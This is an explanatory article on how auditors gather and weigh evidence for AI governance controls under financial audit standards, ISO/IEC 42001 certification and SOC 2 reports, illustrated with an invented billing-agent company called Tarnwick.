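# Audit and Attestation Evidence for AI Governance Controls

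## Controls, evidence and assurance: the basic ideas

Audit and attestation evidence for AI governance is the material an organisation uses to show others that it follows its own rules for AI. A company that builds or uses an AI system usually writes a policy for it that says, for example, who may change the system and what tests must come before a change. Staff can ignore the policy, so auditors judge whether they followed it from evidence, which means records, observations and test results.

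Most people who ask for evidence of controls cannot check the controls themselves. A customer about to hand its billing enquiries to a vendor's AI agent cannot watch how the vendor operates. A regulator must decide whether a firm has met a legal duty, and board members are accountable for daily work they never see. Investors have been in this position for far longer. According to the Center for Audit Quality's *Guide to Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019), a company that wants to raise money on public markets needs investors to trust its financial reports, and management relies partly on controls to produce reliable ones.

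Most of the vocabulary comes from financial audit. In the United States, the PCAOB's *AU Section 326* (1980) required auditors to gather "sufficient competent evidential matter" before giving an opinion. Information security adopted the method when companies began keeping their data on other firms' computers, which led to SOC 2, an accountant's report on a service company's controls. ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems (the policies, roles, processes and records through which an organisation governs its AI), followed in 2023. The financial audit rules are still changing. In August 2026 the IAASB (2026), the board that writes international auditing standards, proposed a new definition of audit evidence to suit digital records, and its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final text for the last quarter of 2027.

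### From a policy to an auditor's conclusion

Tarnwick, an invented company, sells an AI agent that answers billing questions and can issue refunds of up to $200. Company policy requires every change to the model or its instructions to pass an evaluation (here, a set of test conversations with a pass mark) and get a named person's approval before going live. Tarnwick makes 240 such changes a year, roughly one every working day.

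A control is the specific action or mechanism meant to make the policy hold in practice. At Tarnwick, the release software blocks a new version from going live until someone has attached an evaluation result and an approval. At another company, the control might be a manager who reads each request and replies by email, though a busy engineer can skip that step more easily.

A control should leave a record each time it operates, but some controls leave none. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is the US regulator of public-company auditors. In *AS 2201*, its standard on auditing controls over financial reporting, it accepts that there may be no documents for something like management's philosophy. The auditor then has to ask questions and watch people work, which gives weaker evidence.

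Tarnwick's managers next make a management assertion, the organisation's own statement that its controls meet stated criteria. They might assert that every change between 1 January and 31 December had a passed evaluation and a named approval before release. Criteria are the benchmarks for judging the assertion, and a promise to "test changes responsibly" contains none. The auditor compares the records with the assertion and reaches a conclusion. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the current US standard on audit evidence, evidence against the assertion counts as much as evidence for it. In Britain, the Financial Reporting Council's (FRC) *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 500* (2025) goes further and treats managers' refusal to sign a statement the auditor has requested as evidence in itself.

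These standards were written with financial statements in mind. The IAASB's international standard *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) extends their ideas to assurance on anything other than historical financial information, and has the same two tests of evidence. Applying these ideas to an AI company's release process still takes judgement, because the detailed examples concern invoices and inventory.

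### Design and operation

Suppose Tarnwick's release software accepts an approval from the engineer who wrote the change, or the evaluation contains no refund requests. Staff could then follow the procedure perfectly 240 times and still release a faulty refund instruction to customers. The control lacks design effectiveness, which means it would not achieve its purpose even if everyone carried it out as described.

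A control has operating effectiveness if people carried it out as described throughout a given period. The PCAOB also asks whether the person performing the control has the authority and competence to do so, so an approval that a trainee clicks through using a manager's login would not qualify.

Auditors commonly examine design with a walkthrough. They follow one item from its origin through the company's systems, using the same documents and software as the staff, and question people at each important step. At Tarnwick that would mean tracing one change from an engineer's first edit to the live agent. The PCAOB considers a walkthrough ordinarily enough to judge design. It may also be enough to judge operation where the risk is low, but one well-handled change is weak evidence about the other 239. Auditors use sampling methods to decide how many more to examine.

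Some of the changes the auditor examines may be exceptions, meaning that the control did not operate as described. One exception does not necessarily make a control ineffective, because the PCAOB does not require a control to operate without any deviation to be considered effective. But it notes that auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control is ineffective than to conclude that it is effective.

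### Enough evidence, and the right kind

Auditing standards require evidence to be sufficient and appropriate. Sufficiency measures its quantity, and appropriateness measures its quality, which the PCAOB divides into relevance and reliability. A riskier control calls for more evidence, while better evidence reduces the need for corroboration. But more evidence does not make up for poor quality. If a Tarnwick employee can freely edit the approval spreadsheet, 240 rows of it are hardly more convincing than 20.

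Relevance is easy to get wrong because it depends on the direction in which the auditor works. The FRC gives the example of a company that may have understated its debts. The auditor has to look at unpaid invoices, suppliers' statements and later payments, where a missing debt might turn up, because checking the debts already in the books won't reveal it. Similarly, an auditor at Tarnwick who wants to find changes that went live without approval has to start from a log of what went live and trace each change back to its approval. Starting from the list of approvals and confirming that each is genuine would never reveal an unapproved change.

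US government auditors also look for validity. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, defines this in its *Requirements* for evidence as the extent to which evidence represents what it purports to represent. A "passed" result at Tarnwick is valid evidence for a release only if the evaluation ran on the version that customers received. If an engineer made an edit after the test, the record is genuine but describes a different version from the one customers received.

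### Which sources auditors trust most

For tests of controls, the PCAOB ranks the auditor's methods by the evidence they ordinarily produce. Inquiry (asking people) ranks lowest, followed by observation, inspection of documents and re-performance, in which the auditor independently carries out the control again. The PCAOB and the FRC also give general rules about sources of evidence, which together yield roughly the order below, from weakest to strongest, for evidence that a particular change was approved before release.

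| Source | Example at Tarnwick | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| An employee's word | The release manager tells the auditor that every change gets approval | Inquiry alone cannot support a conclusion that a control works |
| A signed statement | The manager signs the same claim at year-end | Written evidence is better than oral, but this is the same person's claim, made after the event |
| A copy from the company | A screenshot or exported spreadsheet of approvals | Originals are better than copies, which someone may have altered |
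| An original company record | The approval entry in the release software, made at the time | Its reliability depends on Tarnwick's controls over who can edit entries |
| An outside record, passed on by the company | The cloud host's log of when the new version started, forwarded by Tarnwick | The source is independent, but the file has been through Tarnwick's hands |
| An outside record, obtained directly | The same log, sent by the host straight to the auditor | The source is independent and Tarnwick has had no chance to change the file |

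The host's log can establish when a version started, but the auditor still needs the approval entry to compare it with. The FRC notes that consistent evidence from different sources ordinarily gives more assurance than the same items considered individually. It also warns that the general rules have important exceptions. For example, an independent source may not know the subject.

Obtaining a record directly does not make it independent. An auditor who downloads the approvals from Tarnwick's release software does not have to rely on an employee's spreadsheet, but the data are still Tarnwick's. For information that a company produces itself, the PCAOB expects the auditor to test its accuracy and completeness, or to test the controls over them. A newer PCAOB rule covers electronic information that a company receives from outside and passes on to the auditor, such as the forwarded log. The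 auditor must understand where the information came from and how the company handled it, then either check it for modifications or test the controls over its handling. The Wisconsin accountants' institute (WICPA) reported in *PCAOB publishes guidance related to audit evidence amendments* (2025) that the rule applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. The PCAOB does not expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents. They must follow up signs of forgery, but they may miss a forgery that shows no signs.

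The weak sources at the top of the table are still useful because people can explain why a record looks odd or mention an undocumented release route. GAO advises that testimony is generally more reliable from someone who is unbiased, has direct knowledge and can speak freely. An engineer may not be able to speak freely with the head of engineering in the room. Observation has a related weakness, since people who know an auditor is watching may follow the procedure more carefully than usual.

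### What proof of Tarnwick's policy would look like

For each change, an auditor would want to find:

- an identifier for the exact version of the model and instructions that went live, with the time of release;
- the evaluation result, with the pass mark and the identifier of the version tested;
- the approver's name and the time of approval;
- the name of whoever wrote the change.

The checks are then simple. The version tested must be the version released. The result must meet the pass mark, and both the result and the approval must come before the release. The approver must be someone Tarnwick has authorised and, if the control is well designed, someone other than the author. Finally, the number of releases must match the number of approvals. If the host's log has 240 releases and the approval system has 237 approvals, Tarnwick has to explain why three changes have no recorded approval.

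Morgan (2026) proposes that companies running AI systems keep one version-controlled bundle linking the model version, datasets, configuration, policies and evaluation records, so that they can demonstrate compliance with "verifiable artefacts rather than declarative claims". The proposal is conceptual, and Morgan leaves testing it in real organisations to future research. Linking records matters because, if evaluation results sit in one tool and approvals in another with no shared version number, an auditor may have 240 genuine results and 240 genuine approvals but be unable to match them.

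A complete set of such records would support the assertion that Tarnwick followed its release policy, but it would not establish whether the agent gives the right refunds.

### Three uses of the word "attestation"

Inside companies, an attestation is usually a signed statement in which an employee, control owner, vendor or executive declares that they have met a duty. The US government's own auditor, GAO, also uses attestations. It asks its analysts and auditors to attest to their independence every two weeks, according to its *Updating Government Auditing Standards*. The signature makes someone responsible. As evidence that a control operated, a signed attestation belongs in the second row of the table.

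Accountants also use "attestation" for a whole engagement. Under the IAASB's definition, someone other than the accountant measures the subject against the criteria, and the accountant then gives a conclusion on the result. "Examination" is a clearer name for the case in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on a management assertion. For example, Tarnwick's chief executive would make a signed attestation by signing the assertion about the 240 changes, and an accounting firm would perform an examination by testing that assertion and giving an opinion on it.

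Engineers use "attestation" in another sense. A cryptographic attestation is a machine-signed statement that particular software or a particular model ran in a particular environment. Tarnwick's servers could produce one to establish which version of the agent was running on a given day. An auditor could check the signature without relying on any employee's memory, but would still not know whether anyone had approved that version.

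### Who audits, and for whom

Internal audit is part of the company, so its independence cannot mean coming from outside. *The Impact of the New Global Internal Audit Standards* (2025), from the New Jersey accountants' society (NJCPA), summarises the profession's new global standards, under which internal audit's purpose includes advising the board and management as well as providing assurance. The Chartered IIA, the British institute of internal auditors, quotes the standards' definition of independence as freedom from conditions that may impair the function's ability to do its work without bias. In practice that means answering directly to the board, so that the head of engineering cannot suppress an awkward finding about releases.

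In a customer audit, a customer uses its contractual right to send questions, read documents or visit. The customer has good reason to be strict, but it sees only what the contract allows, and other customers seldom learn what it found. If Tarnwick had fifty large customers, its staff might answer the same questions about releases fifty times.

An independent audit replaces much of that repetition with one report from an outside firm that has no stake in the result. The company usually chooses and pays the firm, which strains its independence, and the professional rules exist partly to limit that strain. The PCAOB lets the outside auditor use more of the work of the company's own people the more competent and objective they are, but rules out work by anyone with low objectivity, however competent. The outside firm could therefore save some effort by using the work of Tarnwick's internal auditors,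 but not by using the release manager's review of the manager's own approvals.

Independent accountants also offer different degrees of confidence. With reasonable assurance, the accountant does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and then states an opinion. The Center for Audit Quality (2022) describes this as "a high but not absolute level of assurance", the same in an examination as in a financial audit. With limited assurance, which US accountants call a review, the accountant does less work, accepts more risk, and reports only whether they found anything to suggest that the assertion is materially wrong. A client can also hire an accountant to carry out a list of agreed procedures, but this engagement ends with no opinion or conclusion (GAO, *Chapter 7*).

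The choice between an examination and a review affects how far a buyer can rely on a report on Tarnwick. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) is revising its standards for both. *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards*, an article by AICPA staff in the Journal of Accountancy, explains that both use the same kind of evidence, but an examination may need more of it. The draft standard for reviews does not require the accountant to obtain evidence that the client's information is accurate and complete. An accountant reviewing Tarnwick's assertion could therefore accept the company's list of 240 changes without testing whether any were missing.

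## What ISO/IEC 42001 certification auditors ask for

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 ends in a certification body's formal decision that an organisation's AI management system meets the standard, whereas an accountant's examination ends in an opinion. ISO sells the text, but India adopted it unchanged, so the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces every clause and control. Europe has also adopted it, and Spain's standards body, the Asociación Española de Normalización, lists the 2026 European edition as identical to the original.

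Clauses 4 to 10 apply to every organisation that wants a certificate. Annex A adds 38 reference controls, and the organisation selects the ones it needs. Few of these requirements concern how an AI system must behave, and none sets a maximum error rate. Tarnwick has to decide what error rate it will accept in refunds, write it down and evaluate the agent against it, and the auditor then holds Tarnwick to that rate.

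### What the organisation prepares

Tarnwick starts by documenting the scope of its AI management system, meaning the activities and AI systems it covers (clause 4.3). Its managers define the scope as "development and operation of the billing agent". Auditors need this document early because it limits what else they can request.

The risk assessment (clause 6.1.2) has to consider consequences for individuals and societies as well as for the organisation. A risk register that lists only the money Tarnwick would lose through mistaken refunds would not meet this requirement, because it omits the harm to customers whom the agent wrongly refuses. The auditor asks for the method, the criteria for an acceptable risk and the latest results. Repeated assessments should give comparable results, so the auditor may also ask why two similar risks received very different scores.

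A separate AI system impact assessment (clause 6.1.4) focuses on the individuals, groups and societies the system could affect. It covers both intended use and foreseeable misuse. At Tarnwick, misuse would include a customer talking the agent into refunding a valid charge. The company must repeat the assessment at planned intervals and whenever it proposes a significant change. If Tarnwick raised the agent's refund limit from $50 to $200 in March and its latest assessment dates from January, the auditor will ask why the company didn't repeat it.

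Tarnwick then determines which controls its risks require and compares them with Annex A to check that it hasn't missed any. It records the result in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including or excluding each control. Tarnwick might exclude the control on data preparation (A.7.6) because it buys a finished model and trains nothing itself. An organisation may justify an exclusion on the grounds that its risk assessment found the control unnecessary or that no outside requirement calls for it. It can also add its own controls. The $200 refund limit is not in Annex A, but it belongs in the statement if Tarnwick relies on it to contain a risk. Designated managers must approve the risk treatment plan and accept the remaining risk, and the auditor will ask for a record of that approval.

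Annex B gives advice on implementing each control. Organisations may adapt this advice without having to justify this in the statement of applicability. An auditor who dislikes Tarnwick's test method therefore has to identify a requirement it breaks before raising a finding.

Tarnwick must also run an internal audit (clause 9.2) to check whether the management system meets both the standard and the company's own rules, and whether staff have put it into effect. An outside party may carry out this audit, which helps a small firm where everyone has worked on the agent. Top management then reviews the results (clause 9.3), together with earlier nonconformities (failures to fulfil a requirement), monitoring data and any actions left over from the previous review. The certification auditor asks for the internal audit report and the review minutes, and looks for decisions in the minutes. If the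 internal audit found a problem in April and the June minutes do not mention it, management has missed something it had to consider.

### Stage 1 and stage 2

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, splits the first audit into two stages. KPMG (2025) describes them as a documentation audit followed by an implementation audit.

In stage 1, the auditor reads the documents described above and judges whether Tarnwick is ready for stage 2. A missing impact assessment, or an internal audit that nobody has started, would normally delay stage 2. The auditor also points out weaknesses that could become nonconformities later, so the company can fix them. In stage 2, the auditor interviews staff, watches them work and examines records to check whether the system operates as the documents describe.

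Many Annex A controls only require an organisation to "define and document" a process, so on their own they could be satisfied by a procedure that everyone ignores. Clause 8.1 largely prevents this by requiring the organisation to implement the controls it has chosen, monitor their effectiveness and keep enough records to give confidence that the processes went as planned. However, ISO/IEC 42001 does not specify how long a control must have been running before the audit, so a first certificate may be based on a few months of records.

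The table lists records that an auditor would be likely to request in stage 2, with the nearest controls in Annex A.

| Record | Nearest control | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI inventory | A.4.2 to A.4.6 | Which AI systems does the organisation have, and what data, tools, computers and people does each depend on? |
| Impact assessments | A.5.2 to A.5.5 | Whom could the system harm, and has anyone looked again since the last big change? |
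| Data provenance records | A.7.5 | Where did the data come from, and who has altered it since? |
| Change approvals | A.6.1.3, A.6.2.5 | Who allowed this version to go live, and had it met the release criteria? |
| Test reports | A.6.2.4 | Did the system meet criteria that the organisation had set in advance? |
| Event logs | A.6.2.8 | What did the system do in use, and when did it stray outside its intended operation? |
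| Access reviews | None in Annex A | Who can alter the model, its instructions or the records about them? |
| Human oversight records | A.9.2 to A.9.4 | Did people check the outputs, and could they overrule them? |
| Supplier contracts | A.10.2, A.10.3 | Who is responsible for which part of the system, and what happens if a bought component fails? |
| Incident records | A.8.3, A.8.4 | What went wrong, who reported it, and did the organisation tell its users? |

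Annex A does not include access reviews, which are periodic checks of who can still use or change a system. Clause 7.5.3 requires organisations to protect their documents from improper use and loss of integrity, but for security more generally, Annex D refers them to a separate standard, ISO/IEC 27001. A buyer worried about who can edit Tarnwick's refund instructions should therefore ask for evidence of security controls as well as the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

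Human oversight doesn't have its own control either. Annex B discusses it mainly under A.9.3, the control on objectives for responsible use, and gives the example of reviewers with authority to override the system's decisions. Suppose a Tarnwick employee reviews every refund above $100. The auditor would ask for the list of these refunds and look at how many the employee changed. If the employee approved 3,000 in a row, the agent may be very accurate, or the employee may have stopped reading the refunds before approving them. The auditor could find out which by checking some of the refunds independently.

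A.8.4 calls for a plan for communicating incidents to users, and A.8.3 calls for a way for outsiders to report harm. Neither explicitly requires an incident register, but an auditor can hardly judge whether the plan works without knowing which incidents occurred. By contrast, A.6.2.8 requires event logging at least while the system is in use. The organisation largely decides what to log and how long to keep the logs, subject to any legal duties.

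Supplier controls may be the hardest for a small company to carry out. Under the guidance to A.10.3, an organisation should require corrective action from a supplier whose component does not perform as intended. Tarnwick may have little power to insist on this if it buys its model from one of the largest AI companies. It can at least show the auditor the contract, the supplier's documentation and the tests it runs on each new version.

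### One control, from request to finding

Control A.6.2.5 requires a documented deployment plan and assurance that "appropriate requirements are met prior to deployment". Tarnwick's plan sets out its release policy and requires the evaluation to cover the exact version going live. It relies on the release software for enforcement.

At stage 2, in early September, the auditor asks for the deployment plan and the cloud host's log of releases since January. The log has 160 entries. ISO/IEC 42001 sets no sample size. The auditor picks fifteen releases spread over the eight months and asks for the evaluation report and the approval for each one.

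Fourteen sets of records match. The fifteenth is for version 6.13, which went live in May with the evaluation report for version 6.12. The engineer explains that a colleague spotted an ambiguous line in the refund instructions after 6.12 had passed its evaluation. The engineer reworded the line, created 6.13 and attached the 6.12 report. The approver did not compare the version numbers. When the auditor asks the release manager to attach an earlier version's report to a new version in a test environment, the software accepts it.

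The auditor writes a finding that states the requirement, the evidence and the gap between them:

> A.6.2.5 and Tarnwick's deployment plan require the released version to have passed an evaluation. This is a minor nonconformity because version 6.13 went live with an evaluation report for version 6.12.

The grades of nonconformity come from ISO/IEC 17021-1, not ISO/IEC 42001. A nonconformity is major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and minor if it does not. The auditor chooses "minor" here because the other fourteen releases matched and approvers usually compare the numbers. A stricter auditor might object that the software would accept any old report, so the fourteen good cases depended on people being careful. If five of the fifteen had failed, the case for a major nonconformity would be strong. Several minor nonconformities against the same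 requirement can also add up to a major one.

Clause 10.2 sets out what Tarnwick must do next. It must correct the problem and deal with the consequences, so it runs the evaluation on version 6.13. If that version fails, Tarnwick must also examine the refunds that the agent paid or refused while 6.13 was live. It then looks for similar cases by comparing all 160 releases, and finds two more mismatches. It also looks for the cause, and finds that the software checks that a report is attached but doesn't read the version number inside it. Tarnwick changes the software to reject mismatches. A month later, someone tests the change by trying to attach an old report, and Tarnwick records the result.

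For a minor nonconformity, the certification body can grant the certificate once it has accepted Tarnwick's plan to fix it. For a major one, it must first verify that Tarnwick has completed the correction and corrective action. People who did not carry out the audit make the final decision, so they can question whether a nonconformity was rightly graded major or minor.

### Surveillance during the certificate's life

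A certificate normally lasts three years. For example, the Spanish certification body AENOR (2025) issued the technology company Izertis a certificate that runs from May 2025 to May 2028. Two surveillance audits usually follow the first certification, and a recertification audit comes before the certificate expires. The Danish company Auditdata (2026) has a certificate with a decision date of 9 April 2026 and a deadline of 9 April 2027 for the first surveillance audit.

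Surveillance auditors look at internal audits, management reviews, complaints, significant changes and the response to earlier nonconformities. They do not have to examine the whole system again. At Tarnwick they would pick some releases made after the software change and check that the version numbers match. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, reported no findings from its first surveillance audit in November 2025. That is a good result for the parts the auditors examined, but weaker evidence than a second full audit with no findings.

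The interval between visits also matters because AI systems change quickly. Most of the versions that Tarnwick's customers use between two visits will have been built after the auditor last came. For those versions, the certificate gives buyers reason to expect that Tarnwick is still following its process. A buyer with more at stake can ask for the current version's records.

### How scope and exclusions change the certificate's meaning

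A company can truthfully advertise its ISO/IEC 42001 certification even if the certificate covers only a small part of its AI. In December 2025 the energy company Iberdrola España (2025) announced certification for GURIA, an assistant its employees use. That certification gives customers no assurance about any other AI system the company may have. AWS's original certification, from November 2024, covered Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. Customers of any other AWS service need to check whether AWS has added it since.

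The activities in the scope matter as much as the products. Auditdata's certificate covers the use of AI to support software development and product improvement, in consulting and in internal processes. A buyer interested in AI features inside Auditdata's products would have to ask whether the scope includes them. The certificate's terms also prohibit using it to label products, because the auditors assessed a management system. If Tarnwick had limited its scope to "development of the billing agent", the auditor could have approved its testing and release process without looking at how staff monitor live refunds.

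Narrowing the scope can also change who counts as top management. In the definitions that the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces, top management means the people who direct the part of the organisation within the scope. If a large bank certified one department's chatbot, that department's head could lead the management review, and the bank's chief executive might never see the results.

Exclusions are harder for an outsider to notice. Suppose Tarnwick excludes A.8.3, the control on reports from outsiders, because its business customers already handle complaints. If the agent wrongly refused someone a refund, that person would have no direct way to tell Tarnwick. The auditor may accept the reasoning if the risk assessment supports it, and the certificate would probably look no different. Auditdata's and Izertis's certificates both refer to a statement of applicability without listing its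 contents. A buyer who wants to know about exclusions has to request the version of the statement that the certificate cites. The standard requires organisations to make their necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", so Tarnwick could decline or supply a summary.

Excluding a control does not remove any requirement in clauses 4 to 10. If Tarnwick excluded all four impact assessment controls, it would still have to assess the agent's impact on people under clause 6.1.4. The auditor should also resist a misleading scope, because ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the certificate to state clearly which activities it covers.

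### Who may audit

ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. Certification bodies do that, and accreditation bodies assess them. DQS, a German certification body, says its accreditation from ANAB, a US accreditation body, confirms that its ISO/IEC 42001 programme meets criteria for competence, impartiality and consistent auditing. BSI, the British standards and certification company, has accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from ANAB, UKAS in Britain and RvA in the Netherlands.

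Accreditation bodies recognise one another's work through an international arrangement, so a certificate issued in one country can be accepted in another. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF) coordinated this arrangement until it ceased operations on 1 January 2026. Its successor is Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI). An unaccredited firm can still sell what it calls an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but no accreditation body will have checked how it audits. A buyer should therefore check that the certificate names an accreditation body and that the accreditation covers ISO/IEC 42001.

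ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the general rules for certification bodies. They may not certify a management system they advised the client on building, and they ordinarily have to wait at least two years after any such consultancy before certifying it. As with accounting firms, the client still chooses and pays the certification body.

Someone who can audit a quality or security system may still know too little about AI to question Tarnwick's evaluation. ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (ISO, July 2025), addresses this by adding AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1. BSI (2025), which publishes the British edition, links the standard's competence criteria for certification staff to the newness of the market.

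ISO's published contents list shows that the rules have separate sections on general technical competence, specific technical competence, and how staff demonstrate knowledge and experience. A certification body may also bring in outside technical experts, so an experienced management-system auditor could work alongside someone who understands model evaluation. Almost half of the 31 pages cover audit time, in a binding annex and a set of worked examples. Clients often compare certification bodies on price, and an auditor with too few days will examine fewer records, so these rules should limit how far competition can shorten audits.

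Some early certificates predate these rules. AWS announced its accredited certification eight months before ISO/IEC 42006 appeared, and AENOR certified Izertis two months before. Their auditors may have been highly competent, but no AI-specific international standard for certification bodies was in force. A buyer could rely on such a certificate with more confidence after the first surveillance or recertification audit under the new rules.

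Britain has tried to build up a wider market for checking AI, in which certification is one of several services. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), more than 524 companies operated in the country's AI assurance market, which was worth an estimated £1.01 billion in 2024. The department forecast that the market would grow to more than £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption came down. Independent third-party firms made up a relatively small part of the market, but the department considered them particularly important for verifying AI systems and for serving companies that lacked the skills in house. The British government's website now labels the roadmap as a publication of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government, so the plans in it do not bind that government's successor.

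### How many organisations have a certificate

Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) reports that the annual survey, which counts only valid certificates from accredited bodies, covered ISO/IEC 42001 for the first time in its latest edition. As of 31 December 2025, there were more than 3.28 million certificates across all the standards surveyed, including 1,611,729 for ISO 9001, the quality management standard.

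The figure for ISO/IEC 42001 is much weaker. NovelVista, a training company, puts the total at about 350 certified organisations by mid-2026, citing unnamed "industry compilations". Even ten times that number would be only about 0.2% of the ISO 9001 total. Interest is wider than certification, since 26% of organisations in research published by BSI said they were taking steps to align with ISO/IEC 42001, which they can do without an audit.

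## What SOC 2 reports and AI agent certification examine

Customers often ask a software vendor for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report before they sign a contract. *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* (Pierce, 2026) describes it as an independent accounting firm's report on whether the vendor's security controls are well designed and, in the fuller version, whether they operate as the vendor says. The AICPA writes the rules for these reports.

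The accountant judges the controls against what the vendor has promised. According to the accounting firm Sikich, the reports offer assurance that a company can meet its service commitments and system requirements. If Tarnwick promises in its contracts to keep billing data secure but not to issue accurate refunds, the accountant has little reason to test whether refunds are accurate.

### The parts of a SOC 2 report

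Tarnwick's managers write the system description, which covers the service, the software and staff behind it, the data it handles and the suppliers it depends on. The description also sets the boundary of the examination. If the managers include the billing website and the customer database but leave out the refund agent, the accountant will not test any control over the agent.

The managers also assert that the description is fair and that the controls met the criteria. The accounting firm then gives its opinion on the description, the design of the controls and, in a Type 2 report, their operation. An unqualified or "clean" opinion means the firm found no material problem with any of these.

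A Type 2 report also contains a long table of controls, tests and results. One row of Tarnwick's might look like this:

| Criterion | Control | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC8.1, on changes | The release software blocks any version without an evaluation result and a named approval | Inspected the result and approval for 25 of 240 releases | One exception: version 6.13 went live with the evaluation report for version 6.12 |

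The accountant could still give a clean opinion if the other evidence supported the control, so a customer who read only the opinion would not learn about version 6.13. Tarnwick may add a reply explaining what it has fixed, but the opinion ordinarily does not cover the reply.

### Type 1 and Type 2

A Type 1 report covers the description and the design of the controls at a single date. A Type 2 report also covers how effectively the controls operated over a period, often three to twelve months. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says most customers require a Type 2.

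For a Type 1 report dated 30 June, the accountant would check that Tarnwick's release software could block an unapproved version, but would not examine the year's releases to see whether staff had bypassed it. A new company may reasonably start with a Type 1 because it has no year of records to test.

A Type 2 report also goes out of date. If Tarnwick's covers the 2026 calendar year, a customer who reads it at the end of April 2027 will be using an agent that has changed about 80 times since the period ended. Companies often cover the months after the period with a "bridge letter", in which managers state that the controls have not changed significantly. The accountant has not examined that statement.

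### What the opinion leaves uncovered

A SOC 2 examination produces a report that companies share with customers and prospects, as arc42's *SOC 2* explains. There is no SOC 2 certificate, although vendors sometimes advertise themselves as "SOC 2 certified". A company can truthfully claim to have a SOC 2 report even if the accountant's opinion is damning, so the customer has to read it. Who signed the report also matters. In Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, accountants warn that the push for high-volume work may reduce quality and objectivity.

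In a qualified opinion, the accountant concludes that the controls met the criteria except in a stated respect. If the exception were that Tarnwick was slow to remove access for engineers who left, the opinion would give no assurance on that point, and a former engineer might have been able to edit the refund instructions for months. Clean results elsewhere in the table would not rule this out. If the problems were both serious and widespread, the accountant would give an adverse opinion.

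A carve-out leaves a supplier's controls outside the examination. Tarnwick buys its model from a large AI company and runs the agent on a cloud host's servers. Its description names both suppliers and lists the controls it assumes they have, but the accountant does not test those controls. Tarnwick could ask to include a supplier in the examination, but the supplier would have to cooperate and is unlikely to do so for a small customer. Tarnwick's customers therefore need the model supplier's own SOC 2 report, and they must check that it covers the same service and roughly the same months. Even then, the supplier may have carved out suppliers of its own.

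The report also lists what customers must do for the controls to work, which accountants call complementary user entity controls. Tarnwick might expect each customer to limit which of its employees can raise the agent's refund ceiling. If a customer gives that power to everyone in its call centre, Tarnwick's clean opinion offers no protection against an employee who raises the ceiling to $5,000. The accountant assumes that customers do their part and does not check whether they do.

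### Fitting AI into the existing criteria

Accountants judge the controls against the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which have five categories. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company can choose to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. Processing integrity covers whether a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised, so questions about wrong refunds fit naturally there.

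Baker Tilly, an accounting and advisory firm, recommends bringing AI risks into the existing SOC 2 framework. The SOC 2 criteria build on COSO, a general model of internal control that has risk assessment as one of its five components. An accountant can therefore ask whether Tarnwick considered that a customer might talk the agent into a refund, and then follow up with requests about the controls. The table shows how four subjects could fit into SOC 2.

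| Subject | Nearest existing criterion | What the accountant could request |
|---|---|---|
| Model changes | CC8.1, on authorising, testing and approving changes | A complete list of changes to the model and its instructions, with the evaluation and approval for each |
| Prompt logging | CC7.2, on monitoring for anomalies, and C1.2, on disposing of confidential information | Logs of what users typed and what the agent did, the alerts they triggered, and proof that old logs were deleted on time |
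| Drift monitoring | PI1.3, on processing | Regular accuracy figures, the level at which staff must act, and records of what they did |
| Model suppliers | CC9.2, on vendors and business partners | The supplier's risk assessment, contract and SOC 2 report, and a list of the customer data it receives |

Keeping prompt logs longer can help meet some criteria but make others harder to meet. If Tarnwick keeps every conversation for five years, investigators can trace an old mistake, but an intruder could steal five years of customers' billing details. Tarnwick, not the accountant, sets a retention period that fits its promises, and the accountant checks whether staff followed it.

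Drift is a gradual change in how well a system performs, for example because customers start asking about a new type of subscription. If Tarnwick has chosen only the security category, an accountant has a weaker basis for asking about drift. A supplier can cause a similar problem by updating its model without notice. Tarnwick's change log would have no entry for the update, and every sampled release could pass even though the agent's behaviour had changed.

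KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting*, a webcast for companies and their auditors, lists data quality, model reliability, bias and explainability among the AI risks to monitor. It also covers whether the audit team has the right competencies, an issue that ISO/IEC 42006 addresses for certification bodies.

### Where the AICPA's revisions stand

None of the criteria in force are specific to AI. They date from 2017, and EY (2022) noted that the AICPA's last update changed the guidance and the "points of focus" but not the criteria. Points of focus are considerations that help a company and its auditor judge whether a control meets a criterion.

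The AICPA proposed a replacement on 28 October 2026, in a news release that Targeted News Service carried. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the draft has new points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, training data, automated decisions, disclosure of AI-generated outputs, prompt manipulation and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model uses. The AICPA is accepting comments until 15 January 2027. If approved, the new criteria would apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, but companies could adopt them earlier.

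These additions may not require companies to adopt new controls. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that, under the AICPA's existing guidance, a company's controls need not address every point of focus. The company and its auditor decide whether the controls materially meet the criteria. If the AICPA keeps that rule, a company could get a clean report in 2028 without any control aimed specifically at prompt manipulation. The new points would still make it harder for an auditor to overlook the subject.

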